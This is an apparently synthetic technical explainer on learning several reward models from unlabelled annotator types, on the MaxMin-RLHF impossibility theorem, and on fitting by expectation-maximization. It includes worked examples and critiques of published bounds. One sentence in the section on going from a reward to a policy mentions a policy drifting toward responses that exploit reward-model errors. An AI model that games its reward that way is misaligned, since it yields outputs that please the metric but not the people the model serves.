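# Learning a mixture of reward models from preference comparisons and optimizing a policy for the worst-off type

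## Preference comparisons, reward models and unlabelled types

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers show annotators a prompt and two or more responses, and ask which response is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. In this last step the language model is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

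The usual procedure fits one reward model to everybody's choices. This is reasonable if all annotators are judging the same thing and only make mistakes, but much less so if they want different things. One family of methods therefore assumes that annotators belong to a few types, each with its own reward function, although nobody has recorded each annotator's type. These methods fit a reward model for each type, usually by expectation-maximization (an algorithm that alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the rewards), and then train a single policy to do as well as possible for the type it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known method of this kind.

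### What a preference record holds

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred this answer, as almost anyone would. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" as an illustration. One group of users prefers a reply that affirms their faith and another prefers a secular reply about healing taking time, so an annotator who disagrees with you about these replies has not made a mistake.

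Datasets collect such choices in different forms. PRISM's annotators rate each response from 1 to 100, so a developer can extract a comparison, and even a margin, from every pair of responses. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries, annotators pick the best of four responses. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that this leaves the order of the other three unknown. Both forms reduce to pairwise comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$.

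Most accounts of RLHF include only those three items in each record. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. On that view, there is no reason to record who made each choice. Some developers go further and merge the judgements before training. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes majority voting over annotators as common practice. The original release of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, gave only the mean score from five annotators, though according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a later update added the individual annotations. Methods for finding types need a fourth item in each record, an identifier $h$ for the annotator. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct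 Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, write their records in this form, as do Chakraborty and colleagues in their algorithm for learning rewards.

An annotator identifier helps a developer distinguish indecision from disagreement. Suppose that half of all choices on prompts about grief go to the religious reply. It could be that every annotator is undecided and picks at random, or that half of the annotators always pick the religious reply and the other half never do. Without identifiers, the two datasets look the same. With them, a developer can compare ten choices by the same person. An undecided annotator would make the same choice all ten times with a probability of about 0.2%, whereas every annotator in the divided population would do so. The data still have no type labels, because the identifier shows only which choices came from the same person, not that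 person's religion, country or type.

Comparisons between similar responses also don't help distinguish types of annotator. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models and found that, averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. Annotators who differ in their preference for traditional values will look identical in such data, however many choices each makes.

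### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model needs some rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a paper by Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and a later one by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

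$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance of winning, a gap of 1.5 gives 82%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. So annotators who share one reward function will still sometimes contradict each other, and they will do so more often when the rewards are closer.

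Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $n$ comparisons, which the model treats as independent, the quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_j,y_j^w) - r(x_j,y_j^l)\big).$$

A choice that agrees with a reward gap of 2 contributes about −0.13 to this sum, and a choice against it contributes about −2.13, so large gaps lower the sum substantially wherever annotators disagree. In practice, as Liu and colleagues explain, developers usually build $r$ by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. A pooled fit is one such model fitted to all comparisons as if all annotators agreed.

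The formula contains only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The data therefore cannot fix the zero point, though this hardly matters for a single reward model. A more substantive limit is that no set of scores can represent someone who prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with Rock–Paper–Scissors.

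### From a reward to a policy

Given a reward model, the obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest expected reward. Liu and colleagues give the standard reason for caution. The reward model is imperfect, and an unrestricted policy may drift towards responses that exploit its errors. Developers therefore start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and subtract a penalty for departing from it:

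$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\; -\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta^{-1}$ where most others write $\beta$, so that in their survey a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

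This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. A little rearranging shows why. For any one prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. With a small $\beta$ nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring response, and with a large one the policy barely moves. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

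Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Developers usually approximate the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, turns the solution inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

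$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the policy's implicit reward, which is high for a response if the trained policy gives it more probability than the reference policy did. Developers can substitute this expression for $r$ in the log-likelihood and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They can also use it to calculate a reward from any policy they already have. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on the implicit reward throughout, training one policy per type without a separate reward model.

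### Types and the mixture likelihood

A type is a group of annotators who share one reward function. Suppose there are $K$ types with reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and let the mixture weight $\eta_k$ be the share of annotators who belong to type $k$, so that the weights sum to one. An annotator's type is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context, which affects the feedback but is missing from the training data. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but defend using a small number of types as an approximation with a long history in psychometrics and economics. The developer chooses $K$.

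A simple example has two types of annotators and one prompt with three possible responses. Type A makes up 80% of annotators and type B 20%. Chakraborty and colleagues used the same split in an experiment where the larger group preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and the smaller group preferred short ones.

| | Mixture weight | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
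| Type A | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Type B | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The reference policy is uniform over the three responses, and $\beta$ is 1. For the prompt about a loss, response 1 might be the religious reply, response 2 the secular one, and response 3 a message of sympathy that either type of reader can accept. Each type likes the other's favourite least, and both rate response 3 a close second.

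Now for the likelihood of the data. The model supposes that each annotator has one type and keeps it for every comparison. Given the type, the choices are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model with that type's rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues add the assumption that prompts reach annotators regardless of type, so that the prompts themselves carry no clue. If annotator $i$ makes $m_i$ comparisons, the probability of everything that all $N$ annotators chose is

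$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}\sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^w) - r_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^l)\big).$$

The product over one annotator's comparisons goes inside the sum over types, because the annotator has the same type in all of them. Fang and colleagues define a Bradley–Terry mixture for a single comparison, in which the sum over types applies to one choice at a time. Using that formula for every record separately would treat annotators as drawing a new type before each choice. A dataset without annotator identifiers can support only this approach.

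The versions give different probabilities for repeated choices in the two-type population. Offered responses 1 and 2, a type A annotator picks response 2 with probability 0.12 and a type B annotator with probability 0.88, so a random annotator picks it with probability 0.27. Suppose the same person makes this choice twice (or on two prompts with similar rewards). If types were drawn afresh each time, the person would pick response 2 both times with probability $0.27^2$, or about 0.07. Under the mixture likelihood, the probability is $0.8\times0.12^2 + 0.2\times0.88^2$, or about 0.17. This excess of consistent annotators is the evidence that types exist. The mixture likelihood is harder to maximize, however, because $\log L$ contains the logarithm of a sum and does not separate into one fitting problem per type. Expectation-maximization addresses this difficulty.

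### A minority is not always the worst-off

The worst-off type need not be a minority type. A minority type has few annotators, which is a fact about the mixture weights and doesn't depend on the policy. The worst-off type has the lowest expected reward under a particular policy, so it may change when the policy does. Chakraborty and colleagues do not consistently distinguish the two. In discussing their main theorem, they remark that when a group's preferences are far from everyone else's, this "suggests that u is a minority", where $u$ is the group. But a group can have unusual preferences without being small, and neither property determines how well a given policy serves it.

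In the two-type population, a policy that always gives response 1 leaves type B worst-off, with a reward of 0 compared with 2 for type A. A policy that always gives response 2 leaves type A, four fifths of the annotators, worst-off. The uniform reference policy gives both types the same expected reward, about 1.17. These comparisons make sense only if a reward of 1 means as much to one type as to the other. Adding 10 to all of type B's rewards would not change its members' predicted choices, but it would make type A worst-off under every policy.

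Experiments produce the same separation. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from survey answers in Britain (15% of annotators), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). They measured each group's regret, the expected reward it loses by getting a given policy instead of one trained for that group alone. Under a single policy trained with ordinary DPO on all the data, regret was 3.18 for Mexico, the second-largest group, and at most 0.78 for every other group.

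The weights also reflect each type's share of the annotators, not of the users. Halpern and colleagues list going from sampled annotators to the wider population of users as one of the generalizations a preference model has to make. A type with 20% of the annotators may have half of the users, or hardly any, depending on whom the developer recruited.

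## What the impossibility theorem for a single reward model shows

A pooled fit gives every type the same reward model, so it may serve some types badly. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, warned that reward learning could have trouble with annotators who hold diverse viewpoints. Chakraborty and colleagues formalized this concern in a theorem they call an impossibility result, and used it to motivate max-min training. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much a type loses under the policy trained on the pooled fit, compared with the policy that the same training would produce for that type alone.

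### From diversity to a reward mismatch

The argument starts with the diversity of two types, a measure of their disagreement defined as the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single comparison, this is the difference between the types' probabilities of picking the same response. In the two-type population, type A picks response 1 over response 2 with probability 0.88 and type B does so with probability 0.12, so their diversity is 0.76. For responses 1 and 3, it is 0.44.

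The next premise is that the pooled fit reproduces the weighted average of the types' choice probabilities, $p^*=\sum_k \eta_k p_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the mixture weight of type $k$. With two types, the distance from type $u$ to the average is $1-\eta_u$ times the diversity of the two types. The average probability of picking response 1 over response 2 is 0.73, which is 0.15 away from type A and 0.61 away from type B.

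With more types, the proof chooses some other type $j$ as a landmark and applies the triangle inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p^*) \ge (1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j) - \max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

This is informative only if $\epsilon$ is positive, which requires type $u$ to be farther from $j$ than every other type is. A type halfway between two others fails that condition whichever of the two is the landmark $j$. We therefore learn nothing about such a type from the theorem, however few annotators it has, because the proof defines the "minority" by distance alone.

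It remains to get from probabilities to rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of features with length at most $D$ and training chooses the parameters $\phi$. Changing $\phi$ by some distance can then change a choice probability by at most $4D$ times that distance. If the pooled probabilities are far from type $u$'s, the pooled parameters $\phi^*$ must also be far from type $u$'s parameters $\phi_u$. This is their Lemma 1:

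$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\| \ge \frac{\epsilon(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The bound could be eight times larger, because the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4 and so $D/2$ would suffice in place of $4D$.

### From the mismatch to an alignment gap

Let $F_u(\pi)$ be type $u$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap for type $u$ is $F_u(\pi_u)-F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}})$, where $\pi_u$ is the best policy for type $u$ alone and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ is the best policy for the pooled reward. The gap is similar to regret but includes the KL penalty.

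Theorem 1 bounds this gap in three moves. The penalized objective curves downwards around its peak, so a policy at some distance from $\pi_u$ loses at least an amount proportional to the square of that distance. The policies' log-probabilities differ by the difference in rewards divided by $\beta$. And Lemma 1 says that the rewards do differ. Put together, these give

$$\text{gap} \ge \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}.$$

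Here $\lambda_\psi$ measures how clearly the features distinguish one set of parameters from another, and $L_\pi$ is the reciprocal of the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, so that smallest probability is tiny, which makes the guaranteed gap practically zero. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to estimate how much a real type loses.

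The formula also contains mistakes. The derivation requires the squared mismatch, but the last line inserts the bound from Lemma 1 without squaring it. The correct factor is $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller. An earlier line drops the normalizing terms $Z(x)$, although they differ between the two policies. In either version, a type's size has a limited effect. As its share of annotators falls from half to almost none, the printed bound doubles and the squared one quadruples.

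The claim that a gap exists still holds, because the identity that gives the best policy also gives the exact size of the gap. For one prompt, the gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pool}}\,\|\,\pi_u)$, which is zero only if the two policies are identical.

### The pooled fit is not the weighted average

The premise about the weighted average is less secure. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average ones. This is true if some reward function can produce the average probabilities, but usually none can. The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of response 3 over response 2 to equal those of 3 over 1 plus those of 1 over 2, and the average probabilities in the two-type population don't meet this requirement.

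| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Weighted average | Log-odds of the average | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.47 | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| 3 over 2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

Additivity would require 0.85 in the last row instead of 0.99. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the general point in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In one of their examples, no single Bradley–Terry model fits an equal mixture of two types that hardly disagree. One type gives three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 4, so both rank the responses in the same order.

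With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the pooled fit for the two-type population has rewards of about 1.04, 0 and 0.94 (with response 2's reward set to zero). Its predictions differ from the average probabilities by about one percentage point. This error is enough to make one step of the proof fail, because the inequality requires a gap of at least 0.15 between the fitted probability and type A's, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.88 is 0.14. The lemma still holds in this case because of the slack in $4D$.

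The misfit can be much larger. Dong, Yu and Poupart measure it in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) by adding the log-odds around a loop of three responses. The sum is zero for any single reward, and they prove that the unavoidable loss grows at least with the square of the sum. It is −0.14 for the two-type population but 2.08 in their example, where response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3. Three equally large types with rotated rankings and nearly error-free choices would produce such data. The best single reward then scores all three responses equally, which describes neither the average annotator nor any of the three types. A more expressive reward model would not help. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, finer representations of the responses increased this part of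 the loss because they exposed more comparisons that no single score could reconcile.

The pooled fit does reproduce a ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that it orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. In the two-type population, response 1 wins 63% of its comparisons with the other two, response 3 wins 60% and response 2 wins 27%. This order matches type A's and reverses type B's preference between responses 1 and 2. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that this happens whenever one group's share of the data passes a threshold, which here is about 74%. It also shows that a pooled reward keeps any preference that all users share, so types lose out only where they disagree.

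The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer chose for comparison, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large types and three responses, in which raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first. The theorem does not include this effect. It treats the pooled reward as fixed by the types and their weights, although the same annotators could have produced a different one if the developer had sampled responses differently.

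### A gap that every single policy leaves

A policy trained on the pooled fit gives the three responses probabilities of 0.44, 0.16 and 0.40. By the exact formula, its alignment gap is 0.05 for type A and 0.62 for type B. As the theorem states, the pooled policy serves type B much worse than a policy trained for type B alone would.

However, the theorem compares a single policy with each type's own policy. Type A's own policy gives response 1 a probability of 0.57, and type B's gives it 0.08. A single policy cannot match both, so at least one type must have a gap, even if the developer knew both reward functions perfectly and never fitted a pooled model. The max-min policy for this population has probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, and its gap is 0.26 for each type. It reduces type B's loss but increases type A's. Ordinary training on a single reward function with values 1, 1 and 1.5 would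 produce the same policy, so having only one reward is not in itself the obstacle.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the starkest case. Two equally common types prefer different responses out of two, and each values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy used for both types averages 1/2, whereas giving each type its preferred response averages 1. That requires the developer to know each user's type when the model answers.

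The theorem gives a lower bound on the gap between a policy and the one that is best for a subpopulation, as Shirali and colleagues describe it. Later work sometimes overstates this result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) credits it with proving that single-reward models cannot be equitably aligned across diverse groups. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves conclude that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, but the policy they propose would fail the same test.

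A fairer test of the pooled fit compares it with the best any single policy could achieve under a stated rule. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use average utility as the rule and study the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the trained policy's average. They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons. Without a KL constraint, and when annotators choose their preferred response very reliably, the ratio is at least about twice as large for RLHF. With a KL constraint, RLHF's ratio can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how the developer samples pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves a more pessimistic result, that for any RLHF algorithm there is a population whose average reward the algorithm misses by an arbitrarily large distance.

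Shirali and colleagues give an example of how such a loss arises. Nine tenths of annotators slightly prefer response 2, which has a reward of 1 for them, to response 1, which has a reward of 0.5. The remaining tenth find response 2 offensive, so its reward for them is −10, while response 1 still has a reward of 0.5. Response 1 has the higher average reward, but the pooled fit ranks response 2 first because comparisons carry little information about how strongly an annotator objects. A different single policy could avoid most of this harm while leaving the majority only slightly worse off. The case against pooling rests on this avoidable harm rather than on the alignment gap.

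### Accuracy as one group outnumbers the other

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooled reward models using Tulu2-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and measured how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices on test comparisons.

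| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At 10:1, the pooled model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Its accuracy for the minority falls 28 points between 1:1 and 10:1, and 22 of those points are lost by 2:1. Its accuracy for the majority rises only about five points over the same range. The factor $1-\eta_u$ in the theorem rises more evenly, from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.86 and 0.91. The sudden drop fits better with the pooled ranking switching to the majority's order at a threshold, but four ratios from one pair of simulated groups cannot establish this.

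The totals in the table are unweighted averages of the two groups' accuracies. If we instead weight each group by its share of the annotators, accuracy is 0.686 at 1:1 and 0.689 at 10:1. A developer who tested the model on a random sample of annotators would therefore notice nothing wrong.

A group does not have to be small to be poorly served by a pooled reward model. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled model agreed with one group 56.2% of the time and with the others 41.2% and 40.3%. The experiment was small, with 971 comparisons and a simple logistic regression as the reward model, but the inequality cannot have come from group size, because the groups were equal. The paper still calls the best-served group the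 majority and the other two minorities. Some developers also take the majority's dominance for granted. *PAFO* (2026), a method for data with known group labels, treats the model trained on everybody's comparisons as the majority's model and trains it further on the minority's data.

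## Fitting several reward models by expectation-maximization

If a developer knew every annotator's type, they could split the comparisons by type and fit an ordinary reward model to each part instead of pooling them. If they instead knew each type's reward function, they could use Bayes' rule to infer which type each annotator probably belongs to. Unlabelled data provide neither, so expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess at the reward functions and alternates between these two easier problems.

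### From the likelihood to the algorithm

Let $P_{ik}$ stand for the product over annotator $i$'s comparisons in the mixture likelihood, which is the probability of everything that $i$ chose if $i$ belongs to type $k$. The logarithm of the likelihood is then $\log L=\sum_i\log\sum_k\eta_kP_{ik}$. The E-step (for expectation) holds the current rewards and mixture weights fixed and computes the responsibility of type $k$ for annotator $i$, which is the posterior probability that the annotator belongs to that type:

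$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_kP_{ik}}{\sum_{l}\eta_lP_{il}}.$$

The M-step (for maximization) uses the responsibilities to get around the logarithm of a sum. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log\sum_k\eta_kP_{ik}\;\ge\;\sum_k\gamma_{ik}\log\frac{\eta_kP_{ik}}{\gamma_{ik}},$$

and the two sides are equal at the parameters that produced the responsibilities. If the M-step holds $\gamma$ fixed and raises the right-hand side, the left-hand side must therefore rise by at least as much. The right-hand side is also much easier to maximize, since it separates into one problem for the mixture weights and one for each reward model:

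$$\eta_k\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_{i}\gamma_{ik},\qquad r_k\leftarrow\arg\max_{r}\sum_{i}\gamma_{ik}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^w)-r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^l)\big).$$

The M-step sets each mixture weight to the average responsibility for that type across annotators, and fits each reward model by the usual Bradley–Terry method, with each annotator's comparisons weighted by the responsibility for that type. If an annotator's responsibilities are 0.63 for type A and 0.37 for type B, their comparisons count in both fits with those weights. The developer repeats the E-step and M-step until the likelihood stops rising. The likelihood cannot fall, even if the M-step only improves the reward models without finding the best ones, which is all one can expect when they are neural networks.

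Expectation-maximization is much older than RLHF. Chidambaram and colleagues cite Dempster, Laird and Rubin, who published the general algorithm in 1977. The idea of hidden types of chooser comes from econometrics. Around 1980, economists studying the car market already let tastes vary from buyer to buyer and estimated the distribution of tastes from choices. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) credits McFadden and Train (2000) with the general version of this model, the mixed logit, and Greene and Hensher (2003) with the latent-class alternative, which replaces the continuous distribution with a few segments of people. A mixture of reward models is a latent-class model that uses a language model instead of a simple utility formula.

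EM has been used for just as long in work on annotators, though with a different hidden variable. According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), Dawid and Skene used it in 1979 to estimate each annotator's error rate together with the true answers. *RE-PO* (2025) does something similar for language models, where the hidden variable is whether a recorded choice is correct. An annotator's reliability is the average probability that their choices are correct. A mixture of rewards can give a minority type its own reward model, whereas *RE-PO* would give low reliability to anyone who consistently disagrees with the shared reward. Once a person's reliability falls below one half, *RE-PO*'s likelihood treats their choices as evidence for the opposite preference.

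### One update by hand

Take types A and B with mixture weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose that the current reward models place responses 1 and 2 only 0.85 apart, with A favouring response 1 and B favouring response 2. A choice of response 2 then has probability 0.3 under type A and 0.7 under type B. After one such choice, the responsibility of type B is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.3}=\frac{0.14}{0.38}\approx0.37.$$

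Every further choice of response 2 multiplies the odds of type B by 7/3, so type B's responsibility rises to 0.58 after two choices and 0.95 after five. Under soft assignment, a type B annotator who has labelled only one comparison therefore counts mostly as type A, the majority type.

The figure of 0.95 is also a favourable case, because a type B annotator has only a 17% chance of picking response 2 all five times. The responsibility of type B, averaged over the choices such an annotator might make, is 0.29 after one comparison and 0.56 after five.

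For the M-step we need several annotators, so suppose ten each compared the two responses five times, on prompts similar enough for the same rewards to apply. Eight of them picked response 2 once, and the other two picked it four times.

| Round | Responsibility of B, first eight | Responsibility of B, other two | New weight of B | Probability of response 2 under A | Probability of response 2 under B |
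|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

In the first round, the new weight of type B is (8 × 0.019 + 2 × 0.76)/10, or 0.17. With only one pair of responses to fit, each reward model matches the weighted share of choices, so type A's reward gap grows from 0.85 to 1.18. As the reward models become more different, the next E-step separates the annotators more sharply. The values settle close to those in the last row. The weight of type B stays slightly below 0.2 because a type A annotator might occasionally pick response 2 four times out of five.

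### Hard and soft assignment

Chakraborty and colleagues call their algorithm EM, but their E-step assigns each annotator only to the type with the highest $P_{ik}$. Their M-step fits each reward model to the comparisons of its assigned annotators. This procedure resembles k-means clustering and maximizes $\sum_i\max_k\log P_{ik}$ instead of the mixture likelihood. It also omits the mixture weights, which represent how common each type is.

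This rule assigns an annotator who has picked response 2 once to type B, because 0.7 is larger than 0.3. Yet 63% of the annotators who make that choice belong to type A, because type A has four times as many annotators. Restoring the mixture weights while keeping the assignment hard would send everyone with a single comparison to type A and leave type B with no data.

The errors are less extreme when each annotator makes more comparisons. Suppose the probabilities in the example are the true ones and a very large number of annotators make five comparisons each. One round of each method, starting from the correct rewards and weights, gives the following results.

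| Assignment | Share given to type B | Part of that share from true type B annotators | Refitted probability of response 2 under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, likelihood alone | 30% | 56% | 0.71 |
| Hard, with mixture weights | 13% | 81% | 0.85 |
| Soft | 20% | 56% | 0.70 |

Only soft assignment recovers the true share and the true probability, even though 44% of the weight it gives to type B comes from type A annotators. At the correct parameters, the total responsibility given to type B for each pattern of choices matches how often type B produces that pattern. The weight from type A annotators replaces the weight lost from type B annotators whose choices looked like type A's. Absorbing weight from the other type is therefore harmless when the rewards are right and the data are plentiful, but it makes wrong rewards slow to correct.

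Chakraborty and colleagues' rule overstates the minority's share by half in this example. Its estimate for type B's rewards is nearly right only because two errors cancel. The type A annotators pull the probability of picking response 2 down, while the selection of people who often picked response 2 pushes it up. The errors don't cancel for type A, whose probability is estimated as 0.24 instead of 0.30. The wrong share doesn't directly harm a max-min policy, which doesn't use the mixture weights. All three versions agree once annotators have labelled enough comparisons for the likelihood to outweigh any difference in weights.

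Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on 60 simulated training annotators, 30 from each of two groups, starting from pretrained reward models. After the fourth iteration, it had assigned every annotator to the correct group, and results were similarly good on three pairs of groups. This does not show that the clustering can find a minority type, because the groups were equal in size. They varied the ratio of the groups only when they tested the pooled reward model.

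### Clustering with shared features

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, maximize the same hard-assignment objective but fit fewer parameters for each cluster. They first learn $d$ features of the responses from everybody's comparisons. They then fit only $d$ coefficients for each cluster, which helps when a cluster has little data.

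Their main theorem on clustering describes a trade-off between bias and variance. It bounds the average reward that annotators lose when each of them gets the policy of their cluster instead of the best policy for them personally. With $m$ comparisons per annotator, and leaving out constants and some further estimation terms, the bound has the form

$$\text{average loss}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac{dK\log(m/d)}{m}+\overline{\mathrm{disc}}^{\,2}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

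The first term is variance, which grows with the number of clusters $K$ because each cluster has its own coefficients to estimate. The second is bias, which depends on the discrepancy between annotators and their clusters. This discrepancy is the largest difference, over all reward functions under consideration, between the average log-likelihood of an annotator's choices and that of the cluster's choices. It shrinks as clusters become more numerous and more uniform. The fourth root makes the bound weak, since halving the variance part requires about sixteen times as many comparisons from each annotator.

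The bound guarantees even less for a minority type, because $\overline{\mathrm{disc}}$ is an average over annotators. Putting a type with 5% of the annotators into a cluster that doesn't suit it adds only 5% of its discrepancy to that average. A developer who chose $K$ to minimize the bound could easily decide that a separate cluster for this type was not worth the extra variance.

Park and colleagues give a practical version that trains policies with DPO. It first picks $K$ annotators at random and trains one policy on each person's comparisons. In every later round, it picks another $K$ annotators, assigns each to the policy whose implicit reward best explains their choices, and updates the policies on those annotators' data. After the last round, it assigns every annotator to a policy.

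Their experiment on reward models used human judgements of Reddit post summaries. They took the five annotators who had labelled the most, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and divided them into two clusters. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the clustered reward models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled one. This is evidence that real annotators differ enough for clustering to help, but only for people with thousands of comparisons each, which is enough data for any method to avoid putting them in the wrong cluster.

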